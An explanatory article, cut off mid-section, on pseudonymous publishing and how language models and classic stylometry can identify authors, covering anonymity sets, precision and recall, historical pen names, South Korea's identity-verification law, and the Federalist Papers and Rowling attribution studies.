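# Pseudonymous publishing and the identification of authors by AI models

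## Anonymity, pseudonymity and the ways of finding an author

Pseudonymous publishing means publishing under a name other than one's own. Novelists, bloggers, forum users and employees writing about their employers do it, mostly to protect their reputation, job or safety. Deanonymization is the attempt to identify the person or account behind a pseudonymous or anonymous text. For a long time, this took a leak, a very attentive reader or weeks of detective work. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made several kinds of deanonymization fast and cheap. How much a pseudonym protects its holder now depends largely on what else that person has published and which kind of deanonymization someone tries.

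### No name, a borrowed name, a lasting name

An anonymous text, such as an unsigned leaflet or a referee's report on a scientific paper, carries no author's name, while a pseudonymous text carries a name that is not the author's. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *Anon Terminology v0.33*, a glossary of privacy terms, treat the two as distinct concepts rather than degrees of the same protection. They define a pseudonym as any identifier other than one of the holder's real names, and point out that "pseudonymous" means only that somebody used such an identifier. A pen name is therefore still a pseudonym even if every reader knows whose it is.

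An author's anonymity depends on how many other people might have written the same thing. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guidance document from the Internet Architecture Board, uses the term "anonymity set" for the people whom a given observer cannot tell apart from the author. An unsigned complaint from inside a firm of 4,000 people has an anonymity set of 4,000, but the set may shrink to 30 once a reader notices that the writer must work nights in the dispatch hall. The size of the set depends on what the observer knows, so a text can be anonymous to the public even though the author's manager can easily tell who wrote it. A model trained on a large part of the public web is an observer with an unusually large amount of information to draw on.

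A writer can use a pseudonym for one text or keep it for years. According to Pfitzmann and Hansen, a pseudonym used exactly once gives the same anonymity as no name at all. A lasting pseudonym lets readers follow the writer's work, critics argue with it, and the writer earn a reputation, but it also links everything published under it. An investigator can combine a town mentioned in one post with a former job in another and a child starting school in a third, and a single slip can expose the writer of every post, including those from ten years earlier. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise that a pseudonym protects better the less often its holder uses it and the fewer settings it appears in. Once people learn who holds a pseudonym, only successful disinformation can undo that knowledge.

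### Five tasks that reports run together

News stories about AI "unmasking" writers cover at least five different tasks. Each starts from different material, and a precaution that works against one can be useless against another.

Authorship attribution means deciding who wrote a text. Traditionally, the investigator picks the most likely author from a candidate pool, a list of people assumed to include the author. The usual tool is stylometry, the measurement of writing style, including how often a writer uses small words such as "upon", how long the sentences are and where the commas go. A language model can sometimes identify an author without samples of the candidates' writing. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only the title and abstract of a research paper and five possible authors close to its subject. The models' first choice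 was right about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Such a list already rules out most possible authors, and if it omits the real one, every answer is wrong.

Authorship verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. In PAN, a long-running series of public competitions in text forensics, entrants' programs receive a pair of texts and must decide whether one person wrote both. An employer comparing a hostile essay with an employee's memos faces the same task. Verification can help identify an author only if someone already suspects that person.

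Inferring traits produces a description of the author, such as "probably a nurse in her fifties from the north of England". Robin Staab and colleagues have shown that language models can infer a person's location, occupation and income from ordinary online posts. Such a description may fit thousands of people and still be very useful to someone who can search for more information. That search is part of account linking, which means showing that two accounts belong to the same person, or that an account belongs to a named person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues matched accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, mainly by using facts that people had let slip.

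Naming from memory needs the least input. The model receives one text, with no web search, candidates or writing samples, and names the author from what it learned in training. The best-known example comes from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who described it in April 2026 in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave 125 words of an unpublished essay to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and it listed her as the most likely author. Earlier models had mostly given her flattering but wrong names. Her account details do not seem to explain the result. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026), the model named her again when a friend repeated the test on another computer, and when she ran it through the API, the interface for programmers, with no identifying context. One journalist's test is weak evidence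 about other writers, so larger measurements are more informative, and these come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*.

These tasks are easily confused in retelling. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) presented Piper's result as evidence that a person's wording is nearly as unique as a fingerprint, and called a similar test by another columnist a "search". The fingerprint analogy is inexact because an examiner compares two prints, while Piper's model was given no second text to compare. It is also unclear whether the model identified the author by style, since Piper herself noted that the subject of a political column alone considerably narrows the range of possible authors.

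A reader commenting on *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier's short blog post about the account-linking research, asked whether this was stylometry at all or automated detective work, and whether people who had always been careful about what they revealed were therefore probably safe. That is a reasonable inference when accounts are linked by facts. It does not hold when a model names an author from memory, because a careful writer who has never revealed a town or an employer may still have a recognisable way of arguing.

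### What a model can keep of a writer

Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text, much of it public, such as books, newspapers, scientific papers and forum threads. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve later predictions. The trained model does not contain a library of these documents, but it can reproduce some passages almost word for word. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports extracting stretches of more than 400 words of published books from models after some further training. If a writer is well represented in the training text, a model may loosely associate their name with a few subjects, certain opinions and some habits of phrasing, but it holds nothing usable about most people.

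Because of that association, a model can identify who wrote a text even if it has never seen that text, as with one written yesterday, provided its training data contained enough of the person's other writing. Identification therefore depends on a person's public writing, meaning everything they have published that others can trace to their name or a known username. Nobody outside the AI companies can look up how much of it went into a given model, so Desai and colleagues used familiarity as a stand-in. They gave the model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3.

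A username counts as an answer in such tests, so a model can succeed without producing a legal name. A model that attributes an unsigned comment to a particular Reddit account has linked the comment to the account's history, which may span years, but anyone who wants to identify the person still has to link the account to them.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a model receives texts by 100 pseudonymous authors, all of whom it could in principle find. It names someone for 60 of them and declines to answer for the other 40. Of the 60 names, 54 are right.

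Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. Recall is the share of all findable authors that the model correctly names, here 54 out of 100, or 54%. Precision matters to anyone about to act on a name, because six of the 60 names are wrong. Recall also matters to authors hoping to stay hidden. If the model must name someone for every text and every author is findable, the two measures are equal, and researchers usually report a single figure, accuracy.

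There is a trade-off between precision and recall. Models can output a confidence score, the probability they assign to their own answer, and a user can ignore answers below a chosen level. If a strict cut-off leaves 30 answers, of which 29 are right, precision rises to 97% and recall drops to 29%. A claim that a model is "90% accurate" therefore means little without knowing how often it declined to answer.

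There is a less obvious trap, which concerns authors whom the model cannot find at all because they are outside its memory or missing from the candidate pool. The right response to their texts is silence. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens when the silence fails:

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of authors who are findable, R is recall, M is the share of findable authors for whom the model gives a wrong name, and F is the share of unfindable authors for whom it gives any name. In the example, R is 0.54, M is 0.06 and π is 1 because everyone is findable, so precision is 90%, as before. If we add 900 authors about whom the model has no information, and it still names somebody for a fifth of them, it gives 180 more wrong names. Recall is still 54%, but π falls to 0.1 and precision to 22.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. Most pseudonymous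 writers are not prolific public authors, so this second case is closer to what happens when somebody pastes in a random forum post.

### One writer and six premises

Ruth Hallam, an invented example, is an engineer at a regional water company. For eight years she has blogged under her own name, writing some 300 posts on pipes, reservoirs and how both are financed. She then writes a 1,500-word essay arguing that companies like hers have been hiding the state of their treatment works, and publishes it as "T. Marsh", a name she uses only once. She opens no account in her own name, tells nobody, and leaves out her employer and her town. Nothing but the text itself connects the essay to her.

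By the older rules she has done everything right. The argument that she is nonetheless exposed goes like this:

1. A new name does not remove the traces an author leaves in a text.
2. A model can get from those traces to one person.
3. Ruth has published enough for that.
4. The answer is reliable enough to act on.
5. Ruth cannot cheaply remove the traces.
6. Neither AI companies nor rules prevent it.

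So the pseudonym no longer protects her.

Text keeps traces of its author even when the name is removed. This is the oldest part of the argument and the hardest to dispute. Years before chatbots, Pfitzmann and Hansen warned that anyone who can read two messages may link them by similarities of structure and style, favourite phrases, or recurring grammatical errors. They said a pseudonym used only once gives as much anonymity as no name at all, provided nothing else allows linking. A 1,500-word essay contains many other details that could allow it. Ruth may hyphenate oddly, or cite the same 1990s inquiry report whenever she needs an example.

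Any of the routes above can lead from the traces to one person, and the argument needs only one of them to work. A colleague with a list of twelve water engineers who blog can try attribution. A stranger with no list can try naming from memory, which depends on how much of Ruth's blog was in the training data and had a lasting effect on the model. The argument therefore has a separate premise about her 300 posts. The same model might name Ruth but not the engineer at the next desk, who has never published anything. For that engineer, the argument as it stands fails at this premise.

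"Reliable enough to act on" is the loosest phrase in the list because it depends on who is acting. Another commenter on Schneier's post objected that a language model cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt that two posts came from one person, though it might some day help to justify a search warrant. Ruth's manager needs much less proof than a court does. If a model suggests her name, even with poor odds of being right, the manager can compare her blog with the essay, which means checking one candidate instead of searching for the author. If the name is wrong, an innocent colleague could lose a promotion without ever hearing why.

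The word "cheaply" also matters, because Ruth could always avoid exposure by not writing, or by spending a month removing every habit from her prose, though the essay might then no longer be worth publishing. The question is whether an hour of rewriting, or having an AI model rewrite the essay, would be enough. She has no control over what other people permit. A company can train its model to refuse to identify authors, a court can shield a writer's identity or order its disclosure, and a journal can forbid authors to look for their reviewers. Such restrictions might protect her in practice even if the rest of the argument holds, but a refusal by one company's model does little for her if a competitor's model names her.

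## Why and how people publish under a pseudonym

Ruth Hallam told nobody about her essay, which is unusual. Most people who publish under a pseudonym tell someone, because a publisher has to pay them or an editor wants proof that they hold the job they write about. The main ways of publishing under a pseudonym differ in who knows the author's identity and in what kind of trouble the author avoids.

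### Who still knows

| Way of publishing | Who still knows the author | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Pen name | Usually the publisher, agent and lawyers | Prejudice, expectations set by earlier work, an employer's objections |
| Journal that accepts pseudonyms | Possibly nobody | Campaigns against the author, damage to an academic career |
| Unsigned article | The editors | Dismissal or retaliation by superiors |
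| Shared name | The other members of the group | Personal blame for joint work |
| Lasting online identity | Often friends and some readers | Employers, clients or family finding the writing |
| Throwaway account | At most the website | Any link between one text and the rest of the writer's life |

Charlotte, Emily and Anne Brontë began publishing as Currer, Ellis and Acton Bell in 1846 because, as Charlotte later explained, they suspected that critics were prejudiced against women. At first, even their publishers didn't know who they were. Two years later, Anne's publisher told an American firm that her new novel was by the more successful Currer Bell. Charlotte's publisher wrote to ask for an explanation, and Charlotte and Anne took a night train to London to prove that they were two people.

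William Gosset used a pseudonym because his employer, the Guinness brewery, did not want competitors to learn how it used statistics. In 1908 he published as "Student" a method for drawing conclusions from small samples. J. K. Rowling was already one of the most famous writers in the world when she published a crime novel as Robert Galbraith in 2013. She wanted readers and critics to judge the book without thinking of Harry Potter.

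Academics rarely have this option, because journals normally print authors' names and universities. The Journal of Controversial Ideas, edited by the philosophers Peter Singer, Francesca Minerva and Jeff McMahan, lets authors use a pseudonym to protect themselves from threats to their careers or physical safety. According to Quillette's *The Journal of Controversial Ideas Is Here* (2021), it publishes peer-reviewed work from any discipline. A comment under Daily Nous' *Journal of Controversial Ideas Publishes Inaugural Issue* (2021) quotes McMahan as saying that authors might get into trouble "either with the left or with the right", or with their own university's administration.

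The submission rules of the Journal of Controversial Ideas encourage authors to use their real names, but also let them submit with only an email address, so the editors need not know who they are. If the paper is accepted, the journal assigns the pseudonym itself, which prevents authors from choosing a name that reveals their identity. However, the journal can ask for evidence that an ethics committee approved the research, and such a document would normally name the researcher. A psychologist who ran an experiment might get this request, though it's unlikely for a philosopher with an unpopular argument.

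With an unsigned article, by contrast, the editor knows the author and vouches for them. In September 2018 the New York Times published an opinion piece by an unnamed official in the Trump administration. Techdirt's *Anonymity In The Media & Online* (2018) discussed anonymous speech in response to the piece. The newspaper knew who had written it and described the author as a senior official. In October 2020 Miles Taylor confirmed that he was the author. He had been deputy chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security when he wrote it, and critics asked whether that post was senior enough for the description, which readers had been unable to judge for two years.

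Several people can also share a pseudonym. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay used the name "Publius" for the Federalist Papers, 85 essays from 1787 and 1788 in favour of the new American constitution. *Anonymity from the founding to the digital age*, an episode of the free-speech podcast So to Speak, recounts that newspapers of the founding era were full of essays signed "Brutus" or "A Farmer", and that these names helped to keep attention on the arguments. Since the 1930s a changing group of mostly French mathematicians has published textbooks as Nicolas Bourbaki. Outsiders could guess who some of the members were, but nobody could easily praise or blame one of them for a particular chapter.

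Bourbaki has also kept its name long enough to earn a reputation. *Courting controversy* (2018), a blog post about the plans for the Journal of Controversial Ideas, points out that readers of an anonymous paper can rely only on the credibility of the journal and its editors. Some bloggers and forum users who keep one name for years hardly hide their identity from regular readers, and mind only if a patient, a client or a manager connects the name to them.

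People who use a throwaway account give up any such reputation in exchange for having no history. They open the account for a single confession or complaint and never use it again. The Argument's columnist Kelsey Piper mentions a common case, a former employee's detailed review on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. The reviewer most needs to hide from the employer, who has a complete list of former employees. "T. Marsh" is close to a throwaway too, except that Ruth's essay is much longer than most reviews and is meant to persuade strangers.

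### What it costs

Ruth gets no credit for the essay, so even if it leads to an inquiry, she can't mention it when she applies for a better job. Academics who publish under an assigned name can't list that work among their publications, which matters a great deal to those without a permanent post. Gosset's method became one of the most widely used in statistics, but people still call it "Student's t-test". Shared names can also lead to arguments over credit. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting lists of who had written which Federalist essays, so a dozen of them had two claimants.

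Rowling's pseudonym reduced her sales. The Galbraith novel had sold about 1,500 hardback copies before newspapers revealed that she had written it, and it then went to the top of Amazon's bestseller list. The reviews had already been good, so her name accounted for most of the difference. Any author with an established reputation loses that advantage by using a pseudonym.

Readers also have less reason to believe a pseudonymous author. Ruth's argument that water companies hide the state of their treatment works is much more interesting if the author works for one, but she can't prove that she does without making T. Marsh easier to identify. She could have taken the essay to a newspaper, whose editor would have checked her job and described it to readers in general terms. Readers would then have had some reason to trust her, but one more person would have known who she was.

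A related complaint is that the author escapes responsibility. In Times Higher Education's *Should academics be allowed to publish anonymously?* (2021), scholars critical of the Journal of Controversial Ideas warned that a researcher "can't stop being an accountable moral agent". The objection is stronger for papers that report data than for philosophical arguments, which readers can check line by line whoever made them. Readers of a data paper may need to know who paid for the research and whether the same person has had to retract earlier papers. A pseudonym hides both, and peer reviewers can't check the author's record either.

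A pseudonym can also change how long copyright lasts. In the United States and the European Union, the term is normally the author's life plus 70 years. If a pseudonymous author remains unidentified, the EU instead counts 70 years from publication, and the US counts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends sooner. Suppose Ruth publishes her essay at 45 and dies at 85. Under her own name, the essay would stay in copyright for 110 years. Under "T. Marsh", it would stay in copyright for 70 years in the EU and 95 in the US. If she died at 50, the ordinary term would be only 75 years, and the pseudonym would give her heirs an extra 20 years in the US. An author can return to the ordinary term by disclosing their identity, which in the US means having it entered in the Copyright Office's records. The difference can matter for a novel that keeps selling, though few people will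 care about it for a blog post.

### How pseudonyms failed without any analysis of the text

Rowling's pseudonym, Robert Galbraith, lasted about three months. People who handle an author's contracts have a duty of confidence, but a partner at a law firm that worked for her revealed who Galbraith was in a private conversation with his wife's best friend. The friend told a Sunday Times journalist on Twitter, and the newspaper commissioned a computer analysis of the novel's style to check the tip. Rowling confirmed the story, and the law firm apologised.

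Financial records can help identify a pseudonymous writer even when everyone who knows the name keeps it secret. In 2016 an Italian journalist used a publisher's payments and property records to argue that he had identified the novelist who writes as Elena Ferrante. The novelist has never confirmed his claim. He relied on documents showing whose income had risen with the books' sales, and did not need to compare writing samples.

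Official files can expose an author by accident. John Mackey, then chief executive of the grocery chain Whole Foods, spent years posting as "Rahodeb" on an investors' forum, where he praised his company and disparaged a competitor. This came out in 2007, when the US Federal Trade Commission cited the posts in a court filing while trying to stop Whole Foods from buying that competitor.

Computer files can also reveal who wrote them, because many programs store metadata, which are details about a document that do not appear on the page. Dennis Rader, a murderer who had written to the press and the police for decades as "BTK", sent a television station a floppy disk in 2005. Police recovered a deleted document from it whose metadata included the first name "Dennis" and the name of a Lutheran church where Rader was president of the council. They arrested him within days, and he later pleaded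 guilty. A pseudonymous writer who sends an editor a word-processor file runs the same risk of being identified.

Websites may soon hold more of these records. Software Engineering Daily's *The Death of Online Anonymity* (2026) describes a growing patchwork of laws that require people to prove their age, sometimes with a government ID, before using social media, app stores or AI chatbots. Users can still post under any name, but a company may now be able to link that name to their ID.

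The best-known recent dispute was between the New York Times and a psychiatrist who had written the popular blog *Slate Star Codex* since 2013 as Scott Alexander, his first and middle names. In June 2020 he learned that the newspaper was preparing an article about the blog and its readers, and that the reporter intended to print his surname as a matter of policy. Alexander took the blog offline and left a post explaining that he didn't want his patients to know so much about his opinions and private life. He had also received death threats, and hostile readers had phoned his workplace pretending to be dissatisfied patients. Thousands of people signed a petition asking the newspaper not to name him.

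By then, a curious reader could find Alexander's surname with little effort. This was the newspaper's best argument for printing it, since it is odd to withhold a fact that anybody can look up. But the danger for Alexander came mostly from searches that started with the surname. A patient who searched for a new psychiatrist by name would not have found the blog, but would certainly have found an article in the New York Times. A weak pseudonym can protect a writer for years if the people the writer is hiding from have no reason to investigate it.

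In January 2021 Alexander started a new blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, and gave his full name, Scott Siskind. By then he had left his job to set up his own practice, so he no longer had an employer who might dismiss him over the blog. The New York Times published its article with his name the following month. The reporter already knew who he was, so no one had to analyse his style, and technical precautions would have made little difference.

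Reporters also misidentify pseudonymous writers, or at least name people who deny it. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes a reporter's attempt in 2026 to identify the creator of Bitcoin, who wrote as Satoshi Nakamoto. After computer analysis gave unsatisfactory results, the reporter relied on biographical coincidences and on writing habits such as faulty hyphenation. The man he named denies being Nakamoto.

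Ruth's precautions would have covered nearly all of this. She has no lawyer or publisher who could talk, nobody paid her, and no reporter knows there is anything to ask about.

### Who needs protection, and from whom

Piper describes herself as "slightly fanatically on the pro-anonymity side". Her reason is that societies easily make it impossible to voice reasonable opinions or live decent lives. For most of American history, gay people like her could hardly have described their lives under their own names. In such a society, she writes in The Argument, anonymity is the only protection an outcast has. She also defends anonymity for outcasts whose ideas were badly wrong, who she thinks far outnumbered those who were right.

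She accepts a great deal of abuse and propaganda in exchange for hearing the occasional important thing that would get someone fired if they said it under their own name. Her argument is therefore hard to refute by showing that most anonymous writing is bad. A critic has to show either that the important things would come out anyway or that the abuse does more damage than she allows.

Emily Bazelon, then a senior editor at Slate, took the first route. The digital-rights group EFF (2013), which disagreed with her, quoted her as saying that losing anonymity would matter to a dissident in Syria, but that in a free country it is nearly always better for people to "own up to what they are saying". She made an exception for people truly at risk, such as victims of domestic violence. This exception is hard to apply, because somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a person who must first identify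 themselves to a moderator has already taken part of the risk. It also might not cover Ruth, who isn't a dissident or a victim of violence but could still lose her career.

A writer for The New Atlantis, an American magazine on technology and society, argued that anonymity should be hard to achieve because it is only rarely necessary. He expected the difficulty to deter casual haters but not people with a real need, who can find some subterfuge even where a website insists on real names. This is a sensible way to sort people without asking them to justify themselves, but it assumes that the subterfuge works. If a model can identify a careful author from the text alone, subterfuge no longer gives much protection to the people who need it.

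The marketing professor Scott Galloway argues against anonymity. He points out that the signatories of the Declaration of Independence put their names to it, and that people are more likely to post defamatory things when they expect no consequences. He also accuses technology companies of exaggerating the value of anonymity to avoid responsibility for the harm they do. The history also supports the other side, since eleven years after the Declaration "Publius" was defending the constitution in the newspapers. Mackey's posts are better evidence for Galloway's view, because a chief executive who talks down a competitor under an invented name deceives investors in a way he could not under his own.

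According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, an American senator announced a bill to ban online anonymity, the subject came up in the debate over Britain's Online Safety Act, and bills to restrict it are frequent in Brazil. In spring 2026, the trailer for The Argument's new podcast included the question "Should we abolish internet anonymity?" Demsas explains in *Matthew Yglesias vs. Jerusalem Demsas* that each week one host defends a position and then both argue about it. Piper mentions that the two of them argued about this question but doesn't say who took which side.

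### What happened when South Korea checked names

South Korea is the best place to look for evidence because it required people to identify themselves before posting and later dropped the rule. The law took effect in July 2007. Lee (2012) reported for the Associated Press, in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, that it followed a series of celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. The law first applied to 37 websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and from 2009 to 153 websites, including smaller ones.

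The phrase "real-name law" is misleading, because users had to verify their identity with a national registration number but most sites still showed only a nickname. According to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), website operators had to store the identities and give them to investigators on request. The law was therefore a test of what happens when writers are pseudonymous to each other but know that the authorities can identify them.

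The country's communications regulator found that the law had little effect. Malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and 13.0% in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). The comparison is crude because the law was already in force for the last five months of 2007.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, a 2012 conference paper, looked more closely at two political forums. On the one where people used nicknames, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after it. Between the same two periods a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%, so the time of year doesn't explain the drop. On the other forum, which had always displayed real names, the share barely changed, from 4.66% to 4.71%. Participation on the nickname forum dropped for only a few weeks.

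This is decent evidence that the check changed something, with two reservations. First, when Cho and Kim followed individual users who had sworn before the law, those who posted only once were less likely to swear again, but the heaviest posters were more likely to. Part of the overall fall may therefore come from changes in who was posting and how much. Second, the use of 52 "slanderous" expressions, their other measure, fell from about 31% of posts to 23%, but the list included vulgar nicknames for the president and other politicians. A drop in those could mean that people had become more civil or more careful about insulting the government.

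Cho and Kwon's later study, *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015), found the opposite. It compared 13,219 political comments posted on 26 news sites during the two-week election campaign of April 2012, when the law was being phased out and many sites had already stopped applying it. On sites that still checked identities, 18.1% of comments contained insults or swear words, compared with 11.5% on the rest. The figure was 10.7% for comments from people who had logged in with a social media account, which usually showed their profile picture, and 17.0% for other comments.

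The gap is weak evidence that identity checks make people ruder. Only five of the sites still applied the law, and 71 heavy commenters wrote nearly half of the comments on them, so a few bad-tempered regulars could account for much of the difference. Commenters also chose whether to attach a profile, and people who mean to be abusive have a good reason not to. Still, the pattern fits the earlier result from the real-name forum, where heavy posters hardly swore. People seem to behave better when readers can see who they are than when only an official could find out.

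If that is right, a lasting pseudonym might have some of the same effect without a legal name, since it also gives the writer something to lose. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, studied a website that began to show each user's past comments. Malicious comments declined, but so did comments of every other kind, so part of the gain in civility came from people commenting less. We can't tell from the numbers whether the people who left had anything worthwhile to say.

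Anonymity may also be less to blame for online abuse than it seems. Asia Business Daily's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?* reports only a weak connection between anonymity and hostility in an analysis of about 8,000 people. A few aggressive users post so visibly that the internet seems more hostile than it is.

The harms of the Korean law were easier to measure. Websites that stored verified identities attracted hackers, and one attack, on the company behind the social network Cyworld, exposed the personal data of more than 35 million people, over half the population. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* concluded that the system had contributed to self-censorship. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. According to CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*, a summary in a database of digital-rights cases, the court found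 the aim of preventing illegal posts legitimate but held that the state could have pursued it by less restrictive means. The court later rejected a similar rule for news sites during election campaigns. In the translation published by Election Judgments, it objected that only "abstract possibilities" of a decline in unlawful speech supported the restrictions, which applied when free political expression matters most.

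## Identifying an author by style from a list of candidates

An investigator who has no leak, payment record or stored ID can still compare the text with the earlier writing of each candidate on a list. Statisticians showed how to do this in the early 1960s. Some of the newest methods have a language model search tens of thousands of texts, but like the older methods, they go wrong when the real author isn't on the list.

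### Why small words give away more than rare ones

Unusual words are weaker clues to an author than they seem, because they mostly depend on the subject. Ruth's essay and blog might both mention "sludge dewatering", but so would almost any engineer who writes about treatment works. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) found that the rate of the word "war" ranged from zero to more than 14 per thousand words in both Alexander Hamilton's papers and James Madison's. A rare word also usually doesn't appear in the text in question, which leaves nothing to compare.

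Function words, such as "of", "by", "upon" and "while", appear in every text, whatever its subject, and each writer uses them at fairly steady rates. These habits are hard to suppress because writers pay little attention to them. The computer scientist Patrick Juola describes a psychology experiment on such words in Scientific American's *How a Computer Program Helped Show J.K. Rowling write A Cuckoo's Calling*. People heard a sentence about raccoons that raced up a tree while dogs raced around "them". Minutes later, most couldn't tell whether the last word had been "them" or "it".

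Punctuation and short sequences of characters can also help identify an author. The four characters "n th", for example, occur whenever someone writes "in the", so counting such sequences captures small words, word endings and spacing together. Not every measurable habit helps. Average sentence length doesn't distinguish Hamilton from Madison, for example, because Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

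A single writing habit reveals very little about who wrote a text. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the privacy researcher Arvind Narayanan estimates that a writer's preference for "since" or "because" typically gives less than one bit of information, and one bit halves the number of possible authors. The blogger dynomight calculates that singling out one of the 490 million people in the English-speaking world takes about 29 bits. That would require at least 30 unrelated habits, and in practice many more because habits overlap. Picking one author from a list of twelve takes less than four bits, so a short list makes identification much easier.

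### Weighing the evidence in the Federalist Papers

Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written 12 of the Federalist essays. Mosteller and Wallace estimated the odds that each man wrote a given disputed essay. For each word, they compared how likely the observed number of uses would be if Hamilton had written the essay with how likely it would be if Madison had.

Their simplest example uses the word "also". Suppose Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. In a paper of 2,000 words, we would then expect 0.5 uses from Hamilton and 1 from Madison. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of x uses when we expect λ:

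P(x) = e^(−λ) λ^x / x!

The probability that the paper contains "also" four times is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote it and 0.0153 if Madison did. The ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, is about 10 to 1 in favour of Madison.

To combine several words, one multiplies their likelihood ratios or, more conveniently, adds the logarithms. For a word that Hamilton uses h times per thousand words and Madison m times, and that occurs x times in a paper of w thousand words, the log of the ratio is:

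log ratio = x ln(h/m) − w(h − m)

Positive values favour Hamilton and negative values favour Madison. The table applies the formula to an invented paper of 2,000 words. The rates for the first three words are simplified rates from Mosteller and Wallace's example, and those for "upon" are close to what they found in Hamilton's and Madison's writing.

| Word | Expected from Hamilton | Expected from Madison | Found | Log ratio |
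|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | −2.27 |
| an | 12 | 9 | 7 | −0.99 |
| because | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | +0.10 |
| upon | 6 | 0.33 | 0 | −5.67 |

The scores for the first three words add up to −3.16, or odds of about 24 to 1 for Madison. "Because" contributes almost nothing, since both men use it about equally often. Adding "upon" brings the total to −8.83, or about 6,800 to 1. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand, so its absence from a paper of this length is strong evidence against Hamilton.

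These odds assume that the two men were equally likely to have written the paper before the word counts were considered. A historian who started with odds of 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour him by about 100 to 1 after seeing the four uses of "also". Later methods also depend on the starting odds, so evidence strong enough to decide between two candidates may be too weak to identify one among thousands.

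In the actual study, Mosteller and Wallace used 30 words, chosen from a pool of 165, and estimated how often each man used them from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. Words chosen because their rates differ strongly in a sample usually differ less in new text, so Mosteller and Wallace moved the two men's rates closer together. They had counted 0.28 uses of "also" per thousand words for Hamilton and 0.70 for Madison, but calculated with 0.31 and 0.67. In a simpler analysis of theirs, the gap between the two men's scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations on the papers used to choose and weight the words to 4.5 on papers they had held back.

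All 12 disputed papers came out as Madison's. The weakest result was for No. 55, which contained few of the words that distinguish the writers, and even there the lowest odds were about 240 to 1. The very large odds for the other papers are less trustworthy than the attribution to Madison. For No. 49, they were about 540,000 to 1 under a formula that allows a writer's rates of word use to vary from paper to paper, and about 70 million to 1 under the Poisson formula. A group of eight common words, including "to", "of", "by" and "there", contributed more than "upon" did.

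### Measuring distance between styles

Calculating odds for every word is laborious when there are many candidates. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published a simpler measure, called Delta, which became a standard tool for studying disputed novels and plays. It compares how far a text and a candidate's known writing each depart from the average writer, one common word at a time:

Delta = (1/n) Σ |z(text) − z(candidate)|, where z = (rate − average rate) / standard deviation

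Here n is the number of words compared, and the average and standard deviation come from a collection of texts by many writers. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the best match. Suppose an investigator compares the T. Marsh essay with writing by Ruth and by a colleague, using only three words. All the numbers are invented, and the rates are per thousand words.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Essay | Ruth | Colleague |
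|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 6 | 54 | 60 | 54 |
| but | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| which | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Ruth differs from the essay by 1 standard deviation on "the" and by 0.5 on each of the other two words, so her Delta is 2/3, or 0.67. The colleague differs by 0, 3 and 1.5, which gives a Delta of 1.5, so Ruth is the better match. If we added up the differences in the rates without dividing each by its word's standard deviation, the colleague would appear closer, with a total of 4.5 to Ruth's 7, because "the" is so common that ordinary variation in it outweighs the differences in the other words.

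Three words are far too few in practice. At a rate of 6 per thousand, "but" occurs nine times in the 1,500-word essay, and three more or three fewer would be unremarkable. Burrows compared up to 150 of the most common words and recommended the method for texts longer than about 1,500 words, so Ruth's essay is at the limit.

### Four candidates for a crime novel

The Sunday Times asked Juola to check a tip that Rowling had written Robert Galbraith's novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*. In *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, Juola explains that he compared the book with one novel by Rowling and one each by Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid, three other British women who wrote crime fiction. He divided the Galbraith novel into 11 sections and measured four features. For each feature, he counted how many sections were closest to each candidate.

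| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sequences of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

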